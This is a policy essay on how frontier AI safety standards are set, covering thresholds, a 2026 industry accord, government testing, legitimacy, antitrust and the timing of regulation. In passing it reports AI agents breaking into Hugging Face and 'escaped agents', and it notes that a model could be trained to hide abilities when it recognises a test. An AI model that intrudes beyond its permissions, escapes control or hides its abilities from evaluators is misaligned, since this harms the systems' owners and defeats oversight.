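Governments also choose poor measures, and these can last. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same threshold as the revoked 2023 executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less computation than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations the same way he does, those models fall outside its definition.

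It is also hard to tell how much risk a threshold allows. Aviation standards allow an aircraft fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies mostly describe a catastrophe in words and seldom explain how likely it is or why they set their thresholds where they did. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations when it said it had loosely based its thresholds on the US government's biosafety levels.

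The thresholds also differ between companies. Amazon has one for each type of risk, while OpenAI has two, "high" and "critical". A customer can't tell whether OpenAI's "high" threshold permits more danger than Amazon's.

A government drafter might have insisted on better explanations, but probably couldn't have supplied a number like aviation's. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

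### Settling for the least willing firm

In a hypothetical example, five firms have to agree on a safety threshold on a ten-point scale, where ten is the strictest. The strictest thresholds they would accept are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and each would also accept anything looser.

| How they decide | Threshold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 2 | One firm rejects anything stricter |
| Majority vote | 5 | Three firms accept 5, but only two accept 6 |
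| A public body sets a floor of 6 | 6 | Every firm must meet it, including the three that would have refused |

The public floor helps only if it is higher than the threshold that would be set without it. A floor of 3 would raise the unanimous result from 2 to 3 but leave the majority result at 5. A stricter threshold isn't always better, because if the test is unreliable, a floor of 6 could hold back harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

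The majority result also depends on outvoted firms staying. In a voluntary body, the firms at 2 and 4 could leave. The other three might then vote two to one for a threshold of 7, and the firm at 5 might leave as well. Two firms would then have a strict standard, and the other three would have none.

In this illustration, the public body's legal power lets it change the threshold, and it gets the same result whether it sets the floor before or after the firms vote. The order would matter if the firms had already spent heavily on meeting a threshold of 2 and lobbied to keep it. It would also matter if the government waited for the firms and then adopted whatever threshold they had agreed on, which would be 2 or 5.

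The accord probably came closest to the unanimous case, because any of the six companies could have refused to sign. It contains no threshold, which may be because at least one company didn't want one, though the signatories may also have lacked the time to negotiate one. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the ANI news agency. If the updates also require everyone's agreement, the most reluctant company will keep its influence.

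Formal standards bodies don't need unanimity, but a large company can still gain extra influence in them. Each country has one vote in ISO's international votes, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies place experts on several national committees. If the firm at 2 in the illustration controlled three votes instead of one, the majority result would fall from 5 to 4.

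Another interviewee contrasted well-paid industry experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Not all frontier developers are this involved, since interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal bodies. But a government can offset some of the imbalance by sending experienced staff, though only while the standards are being drafted.

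### Building tools that make later change costly

Once people start using a test, engineers write software to run it, auditors learn to interpret the scores, and customers put the scores in contracts. A better test might come out a year later, but switching to it would require everyone to redo some of this work, and the old scores would not be comparable with the new ones. Companies that did well on the old test would have another reason to oppose the change.

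SAFA could gain this kind of influence quickly because it reportedly plans to certify outside auditors. Auditors who have paid to learn its methods would probably want a later government standard to use the same methods.

Public testers can have the same effect. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Companies that expect CAISI's tests have a reason to build similar ones for their own use, even though nobody has told them to.

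Early legal texts spread in a similar way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers sample wording for their own policies. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with these texts, but a developer that copied it could still bring European drafting choices into a policy it applies worldwide.

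*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, predicts that the choices California makes at the start will shape how the state manages AI risks "for years to come". These choices include which companies the rules cover and how detailed those companies' frameworks must be. That lasting effect may be good if the choices are sound, because companies can plan around them. It also gives the state a reason to write down when it will review them.

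### What formal standards should leave out

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards bodies work on better-understood matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management, rather than on the newest practices. ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write a standard, so a detailed method for testing the latest models could be obsolete before it came out. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed tests instead, and the standards bodies would work with them.

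ISO has faster procedures, but they involve less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to capture the result. Wider participation can slow the process further. Some interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi studied one issue, fairness, and didn't design the study to represent all AI standards. People disagree about what fairness means, while testers can usually agree on whether a model has broken into a computer. So a formal body might find it easier to agree on a hacking test, but it would have the same trouble keeping up, because cyber capabilities change quickly.

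Public policy documents also become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report on AI, according to Duball.

This is good advice for formal standards bodies, but it doesn't mean governments should wait for companies. Roberts and Ziosi include government institutes among the bodies that should develop the newest methods. A government that followed their advice would start testing early and bring its results to the standards bodies once the methods were stable.

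The frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared support the same conclusion. They include useful features that general risk standards mostly lack, such as outside stress tests and early warning signs that trigger a deeper evaluation. The standards are better at making a company justify its criteria and check whether its safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine these strengths. However, they compared only documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

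### Five texts compared

The five texts in the table are different kinds of documents. Only SB 53 is itself a law, and SAFA is still a plan. The 2024 federal tests were experiments, so they show what the testers chose to examine rather than what a developer had to do.

| | Accord, 2026 | SAFA, planned | EU Code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal tests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models | No list reported | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage through weapons, serious crimes by a model or loss of control | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development; strength of safeguards for one model |
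| Who sets thresholds | None reported; each company designs its controls | SAFA, for deciding which models need evaluation | Each developer, under the Code's general rules | Each developer, in its framework | Nobody |
| Who tests | The company, with an outside auditor or evaluator checking its controls | Outside organisations, and possibly SAFA | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, which must disclose its use of outside evaluators | The US and UK institutes |
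| Internal use of models | Controls apply during training, but no separate rule reported | Not reported | Developers must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Developers must assess catastrophic risks and send the state summaries | Not covered |
| Incident reports | None reported | Rules planned | To the EU's AI Office, by deadlines that depend on the harm | To the state within 15 days, or faster if lives are in danger | None |
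| Publication | None reported | Not reported | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions | Results after release, except the British biology findings |
| Sanctions | None | Not set out | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

Several of these differences have little to do with order. The EU and California can punish developers because legislatures gave them that power, and a legislature that waited for the companies could still have imposed the same fines. Stan reports no enforcement powers for SAFA, but a later law could add them. The federal testers didn't ask for incident reports because they were running an experiment on two models.

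Dates also matter, because the accord's promise to stop models from hacking in unintended ways came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The 2024 testers examined whether models could carry out cyberattacks, but they hadn't seen an incident like that. Even a government drafter in 2024 might have paid less attention to the problem than companies did in 2026.

The order could explain more of the difference in what companies have to disclose. The EU Code and SB 53 both make developers report incidents to a public authority and publish some information, while the accord reportedly keeps reports inside the company. A company gains little by promising to publish its own failures. But SAFA plans rules on incident reports, and some companies already had reporting channels in their frameworks, so companies can develop such rules without a public body drafting them.

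None of the five texts sets a common score at which a model should be held back, whether companies or governments went first. This suggests that weak measurements and disagreement about acceptable risk are bigger obstacles to setting one than the order in which companies and governments join.

Five texts are too few to isolate the effect of order, especially since they influenced one another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025, and the EU's drafters and California's legislators could both borrow from those policies. Governments also influenced companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Their models were also becoming more capable, which may explain part of the change. Still,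 a legal deadline can probably improve a text even when the company writes it.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of SAFA's three founders, still disagree about what to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

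Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. For N pieces with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, the formula is:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model gave three pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

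This is attractive because testers can calculate a single number without designing hundreds of tasks or deciding what counts as a successful cyberattack. They would still have to agree on the passages. They would also need a common unit, since companies' models divide text into pieces of different sizes.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought companies could easily game it and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

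These objections seem strong. Two models could predict text equally well even though one had practised thousands of hacking tasks and could break into far more systems. A company whose model had reached the perplexity limit could keep giving it this kind of practice. The company could also cheat by making the model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything else. Companies would want their models to look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the temptation on an ordinary benchmark.

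Any limit on capability would bind the leading company first, so each company has a reason to prefer a measure on which it isn't ahead. There is no sign that this motivated OpenAI or Anthropic, and Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's figures is some evidence against it. But this incentive could make an agreement harder to reach once the companies negotiate specific numbers.

The exchange had lasted less than a week by early December, so the companies may still settle on another measure or combine several. On the day of the accord, Dario Amodei had said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion", according to the Associated Press.

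More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Government testers could run perplexity and several rival measures on the same set of models to see which best predicted dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to do this alone, because neither would normally have access to the other's unreleased models. The Commerce Department's testing centre could start with models it already has permission to test, without waiting for the companies to choose a measure.

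## Whose agreement makes a standard legitimate

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic settled on one measure of capability, everyone else would still have to decide whether to accept it. A rival or a foreign government might reject a sound standard because it did not help write it. Political scientists call this a problem of legitimacy. A rule is legitimate, roughly, when people have good reason to accept it even if they would have preferred a different one.

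### Three tests of legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people a rule affects had a say in it, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy depends on whether the rule solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between was open, accountable and fair.

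Schmidt argued that good results can make up for people having somewhat less say in a rule, and that having a say can make up for somewhat worse results, but that a fair process can't make a rule legitimate if nobody wanted it and it doesn't work. A secret or corrupt process, however, can make people doubt everything else about the rule.

| Order and example | Did those affected have a say? | Was the process open and fair? | Does it work? |
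|---|---|---|---|
| Companies first: the September accord | Six developers did; users and smaller rivals had no formal part | Executives circulated a draft privately | Too early to tell |
| Government from the start: the June 2026 testing framework | Voters did indirectly, and some companies commented on a draft | No, the text is secret | Outsiders can't tell |
| Government from the start: the EU's Code of Practice | About 1,000 participants did | Mostly, with three published drafts | Too early to tell |
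| Joint and staged: FINRA | Brokers did, and the public did through Congress and the SEC | Mostly, with public comment and appeals | Partly; its predecessor ignored a pricing scandal for years |

The two government-led examples differ more from each other in openness than government-first and industry-first approaches do in principle. An elected government has an advantage on the first test because voters can remove it, but few Americans chose a president based on his views about who should measure AI systems' hacking skills.

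An organisation can also get good results without being open. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its plant inspections confidential, yet many experts credit it with making reactors safer. NIST developed its 2023 framework through an open process, but the text is so general that it is hard to say how much harm it has prevented.

### Who was missing from the accord

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as the accord's main author. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text, so the government may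 have contributed more than the public remarks on the day suggested.

"Companies first" can therefore refer to very different companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning SAFA, but they signed a one-page text without penalties whose main author opposed a new standards body. Their signatures don't show that they would have written the same text themselves.

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. The absence of two of the largest cloud providers weakens Zuckerberg's description of the text as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft may have found the accord too weak, since it asked Congress for much stricter rules ten weeks later, or it may have disliked the wording.

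The sharpest complaint came from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to banks, telecommunications firms and defence ministries. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the leading American laboratories "a cartel by any other name" in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September, about two weeks before the accord. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects that a few dominant companies would write the safety rules for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

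Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules and gave three rating firms a special status, without publishing how another firm could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms with that status. In 1985 European car makers got a broad exemption from competition law, after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so their makers should control who was qualified to sell and service them.

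In both cases a public authority created the privilege. The precedents are therefore a reason to worry about a government-backed industry body at least as much as about self-regulation, and they would apply more to Hassabis's plan than to SAFA. Publishing the conditions for joining and letting an outsider appeal a refusal seems a fairly simple remedy in the rating case.

The word "cartel" fits some of the companies' proposals better than others. A cartel limits what its members produce or fixes what they charge. An agreement to delay new models could limit output, but a common hacking test doesn't. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also accused the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy", though Kass calls coordinating on safety "a very hard problem".

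Cohere has a commercial interest here. It presents itself as an alternative to the American laboratories, and in April it announced a deal to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha that would create a company worth about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the rules might never apply to Cohere, since Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. But a bank could ask every supplier for a SAFA certificate, and Cohere would then have to meet a standard that three competitors wrote.

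Makers of open-weight models worry that a standard could exclude their models even if nobody intended that. For example, it might require developers to monitor how customers use a model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which developers can't do once people have downloaded the model.

These developers have powerful allies. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang published an open letter supporting open-weight models, and that Cohere and most of the biggest AI companies signed it, though Anthropic didn't. Nvidia also releases open models itself and signed the accord, so open developers had some representation, but small developers and universities had to rely on a chip maker for it.

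No civil society group signed the accord. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. People inside the companies also have no formal say. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned publicly about the danger in the weeks before the accord.

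### The antitrust problem

Agreements between competitors are subject to antitrust law even when their purpose is safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which means deciding whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

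An agreement among developers carries more legal risk the more it holds models back. If five developers agreed to use the same hacking test, they would probably be safe, because common test methods are an ordinary kind of standard. Agreeing not to release any model that scored above 50 per cent without certain safeguards would be riskier, since it would keep some products off the market. An agreement to delay every new model by six months, whatever its score, would look much like a limit on output.

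A sincere concern for safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court wouldn't accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies can also misuse safety standards. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to give them immunity from an antitrust suit.

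In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

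AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrower antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Within about a week of Amodei's call, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Such statements show that several executives wanted a slowdown, but they don't prove that the companies agreed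 to one. Even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous, because a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the damage.

Many antitrust experts think the companies need less than they asked for. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge their plan. One feared that anything less than an exemption or formal guidance would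 start a slippery slope.

But a review letter doesn't stop private parties from suing. Congress gave standards bodies some protection in 2004. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance risks only single damages. To qualify, a body must follow the rules on openness, balance and due process that OMB uses to define a consensus standard, and the companies that take part aren't protected. A SAFA run by three developers might well not qualify, so admitting outsiders would give it a legal advantage as well as a fairer process.

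All this weakens the case for letting companies agree first on conditions for release. If Congress set the conditions, companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their rivals. Informal government approval doesn't have the same effect. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a scheme by oil companies gave the companies no immunity. The companies that signed the accord at the White House probably have no immunity either if they use it to coordinate releases.

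### CAISSI and the White House

Government testers also have a legitimacy problem. CAISSI staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press learned of the request from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

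The request followed a longer struggle over who runs the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

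CAISI was in a poor position to resist pressure. Its director lost the job in April, days after being hired, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The AP puts its funding at $10 million a year, less than the $15 million Axios reported in July and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The AP's account contains no example of a changed finding. The centre also sits inside a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, so its independence depended more on custom than on law even before the request. But CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on models by August, when members of Congress began to ask why. If it still published them, outsiders could compare reports from before and after the change and look for softer conclusions about favoured companies. Without published reports, the centre has no way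 to show that its testing is honest.

### What secrecy costs

The same problem affects the testing framework that the administration refuses to publish. The AP compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. A car maker that knows the test in advance can design for it, which is mostly good because a seat belt that protects a dummy should also protect a person. An AI developer could use the same knowledge to train a model to hide an ability when it recognises the test, so there is a stronger reason to keep AI tests secret than car tests.

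But this is hardly a reason to hide the number of models tested, how long each review took, how a company can challenge a finding, or how often officials asked for a change. These details would help a hacker very little, and they would let outsiders see whether officials treat companies alike.

Secrecy does the most damage when a decision looks political, because a company that suspects favouritism has no evidence either way. A partial solution is to let a few outsiders with security clearance read everything. An inspector general or a congressional committee could check that officials had applied the same test to each company and publish a short conclusion. The public would have to trust these reviewers, but that is still better than having to trust the people who made the decision.

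### Whom the public trusts

Polling shows low public confidence in both the US government and US companies on AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 62 per cent had little or none. For companies developing and using AI responsibly, the figure was 59 per cent. The gap is too small to show that Americans clearly prefer companies to officials, especially since the two questions covered different tasks.

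Americans seem to want rules for AI. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine per cent wanted it to put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Both options put the government in charge, so these results don't show how many people would have chosen an industry body.

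These surveys came before the accord, the export controls and the escaped agents of 2026, so opinion may have shifted. Together, they suggest that many people would want rules but doubt whoever wrote them. A standard endorsed by both companies and officials wouldn't necessarily be more trusted than one endorsed by either alone, because a sceptic could distrust both.

### Whether other governments would accept an American body

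Hassabis hopes an American body could set standards for other democracies too. Gomez told Fortune that leaders and AI executives at the G7 in June largely agreed that democratic countries needed to coordinate. But countries can support common standards without wanting three American companies to write them. Canada and Germany had already signed a declaration on AI and launched a technology alliance of their own.

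Public opinion abroad would make agreement harder to win. In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The question did not cover private bodies. One with respected foreign members might do better, but it might also do worse because the companies it tests would fund it.

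The White House's position also gives allied governments that want enforceable rules reason to hesitate before relying on a body that the US government might refuse to back. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

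The European Union couldn't simply hand over the job, because the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A certificate from SAFA wouldn't cancel a developer's duties, but the Commission might still accept SAFA's test results as evidence, much as it lets developers use the Code of Practice. Britain could do something similar, although its institute temporarily lost access to American models in September, which is an unfortunate precedent.

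Accounting shows how a government can use a private standard without giving up control. Since 2005 the EU has required listed companies to use international accounting standards written by a private board in London. But each standard becomes binding there only after the EU endorses it, and in 2004 the Commission endorsed one without the parts it disliked. A similar arrangement for AI would let allies adopt the tests they found sound and reject the rest. The American drafters would then have to persuade those allies, which is a good reason to include them before the text is finished.

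### Whether trust can come later

Zuckerberg presented the accord partly as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. This suggests the best reply to complaints about who was involved: people will judge a standard by its results, which outside audits can verify, and few who rely on a safety mark know who first wrote the standard behind it.

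Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, and its mark became so widely accepted that many local authorities relied on it. But the insurers had to pay when buildings burned, so they wanted strict tests. AI companies, by contrast, pay for the audits under the accord and lose money when an audit delays a release. The trust that Underwriters Laboratories earned is therefore only modest evidence that the accord's auditors will earn it too.

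The first auditors should be in place by January 2027, so some evidence could arrive within a year or so. These developments would support the reply:

- Auditors publish findings that embarrass the company that hired them, and keep the contract.
- A signatory delays or restricts a valuable model because it failed the company's own controls.
- Developers outside the founding group, such as Cohere or Microsoft, adopt the standard when no law or customer requires it.
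- Incident records that the companies don't control show fewer serious failures at firms that follow it.

The last would be the most direct evidence but will be hard to get. King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 chemical firms, while the accord has six signatories and only a few comparable companies outside it, so one fewer accident at one company could make the accord look like a success. For the first few years, a well-documented case in which an audit stopped a release would probably persuade sceptics more than any statistic, if the auditor was free to describe it.

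## What waiting costs and whether voluntary standards become binding

A government that waited to see how the first audits turned out would know more when it wrote its rules, but companies would release another year's models without those rules. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

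The harm from frontier AI has already proved hard to foresee. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that restrictive rules weren't yet justified because the frontier models of the time posed only limited cyber and biological risks. That may have been true of the models of 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

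People who want to wait tend to stress how little anyone knows early on, while their opponents stress how hard it is to change things later. Collingridge advised keeping decisions small and reversible, and learning from mistakes quickly while they are still easy to correct.

### When another month is worth it

The dilemma can be turned into a simple rule. A government should wait another month before making a standard binding only if:

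expected gain from a better-informed rule > expected harm during the month + added cost of changing course later

The harm from waiting includes only what a rule in force now would have prevented. The added cost is the extra money companies and officials would have to spend because they had another month to build around existing practices.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a rule, there is a 0.2 per cent chance each month of an AI disaster that costs $10 billion, so the expected damage is $20 million a month. A rule written today would prevent half of that, so a month's delay costs $10 million. The delay also adds $5 million to the cost of changing course. But after another month of learning, officials could write a rule that prevents 52 per cent of the damage instead of 50, and either rule would stay in force unchanged for five years. The extra 2 per cent of $20 million,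 over 60 months, is worth $24 million. That is more than the $15 million total cost of the delay, so the government should wait.

| What changes in the example | Gain ($m) | Harm ($m) | Added cost ($m) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| The disaster costs ten times as much | 240 | 100 | 5 | Wait |
| The month teaches officials half as much | 12 | 10 | 5 | Act |
| Officials can correct the rule after a year | 4.8 | 10 | 5 | Act |
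| Nobody runs any tests during the month | 0 | 10 | 5 | Act |

Whether governments should wait depends largely on how much people learn in a month and how long a mistake would last. The size of the possible disaster, which people argue about most, doesn't change the answer here, because a bigger disaster increases both the harm from waiting and the benefit of a better rule. If officials can fix a rule after a year, they lose little by starting with an imperfect one. A law that has an expiry date or lets an agency update the tests is therefore easier to justify early than one that only the legislature can change.

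The example assumes that the danger is the same every month. If a dangerous model were about to be released for anyone to download, most of the harm might come in the next few months, and waiting would be much worse. The example also leaves out the cost of complying with the rule. If compliance cost $12 million a month, today's rule would cost more than the $10 million of damage it prevents, and the government should wait for a better one. Compliance cost is probably the best argument for delay, and it is strongest for rules that could hold back many harmless models.

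The last row of the table matters most for deciding the order of steps. The extra two percentage points come from people testing models and studying incidents, so a government that stays out of this work learns only what companies choose to share. Taking part makes the wait more useful and hinders a later change of course much less than a premature law would.

In a paper, the Tony Blair Institute recommended roughly this for Britain. A narrow first law would build the government's ability to evaluate frontier models and leave thresholds and test methods to expert bodies that could update them. The AI Safety Institute would become independent but wouldn't regulate, so that companies would keep cooperating with it. At the time, the government reportedly planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute thought the commitments were sensible but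 warned that some would be hard to write into law. It also wanted a clear timeline for any later bill.

By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. The institute's testers had learned a great deal in those two years, but nobody had turned what they learned into binding rules.

### How fast standards and models move

ISO takes up to three years to write a standard, and CEN and CENELEC have been even slower with the standards for the EU's AI Act. By October 2025, six months after their deadline, they had decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. They would leave comments from that consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

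The first of these standards came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or policing. It does not cover how to test a frontier model. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, about three years after the Commission's request.

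The EU has since adopted the delay to its high-risk rules, and the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason. The rules now start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points in November 2026. The table shows how much models would improve in the time it takes to write a standard if the best score kept rising by about 14 points a year and the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete kept doubling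 every five months.

| Time spent writing | Example | Rise in the Epoch index | Length of cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | The EU's Code of Practice | About 11 points | 3.5 times as long |
| 18 months | ISO's shortest usual schedule | 21 points | 12 times as long |
| 36 months | ISO's longest usual schedule | 42 points | Almost 150 times as long |

The bottom row is an illustration rather than a forecast, since few trends this steep last three years. But even if drafting takes only nine months, a hacking test that was difficult at the start could be fairly easy by the end. A standard for how a company reports incidents or appoints auditors would go out of date much more slowly.

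At this pace, a month of testing can teach officials a lot, because new models may reveal new dangers. But what they learn about this year's models may be out of date by next year, which reduces the value of waiting for it. On balance, fast progress probably favours early rules that officials expect to replace, provided they do replace them. That isn't guaranteed, since California's SB 53 still uses a threshold from a 2023 federal order.

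### What companies will accept to avoid a law

Waiting can also change what companies are willing to agree to. If a mandate would cost a company 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the company should accept a voluntary standard that costs up to 50 to avert it. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the company should accept only up to 10. A government that promises to hold back until companies agree may therefore get a weaker agreement.

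The idea comes from economic research on pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that firms would generally agree to cut pollution further when legislation was more likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998; published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled the decision in three steps. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. The firms then produce and sell their goods. If the firms cut enough pollution voluntarily, the public doesn't lobby, and both sides avoid a political fight.

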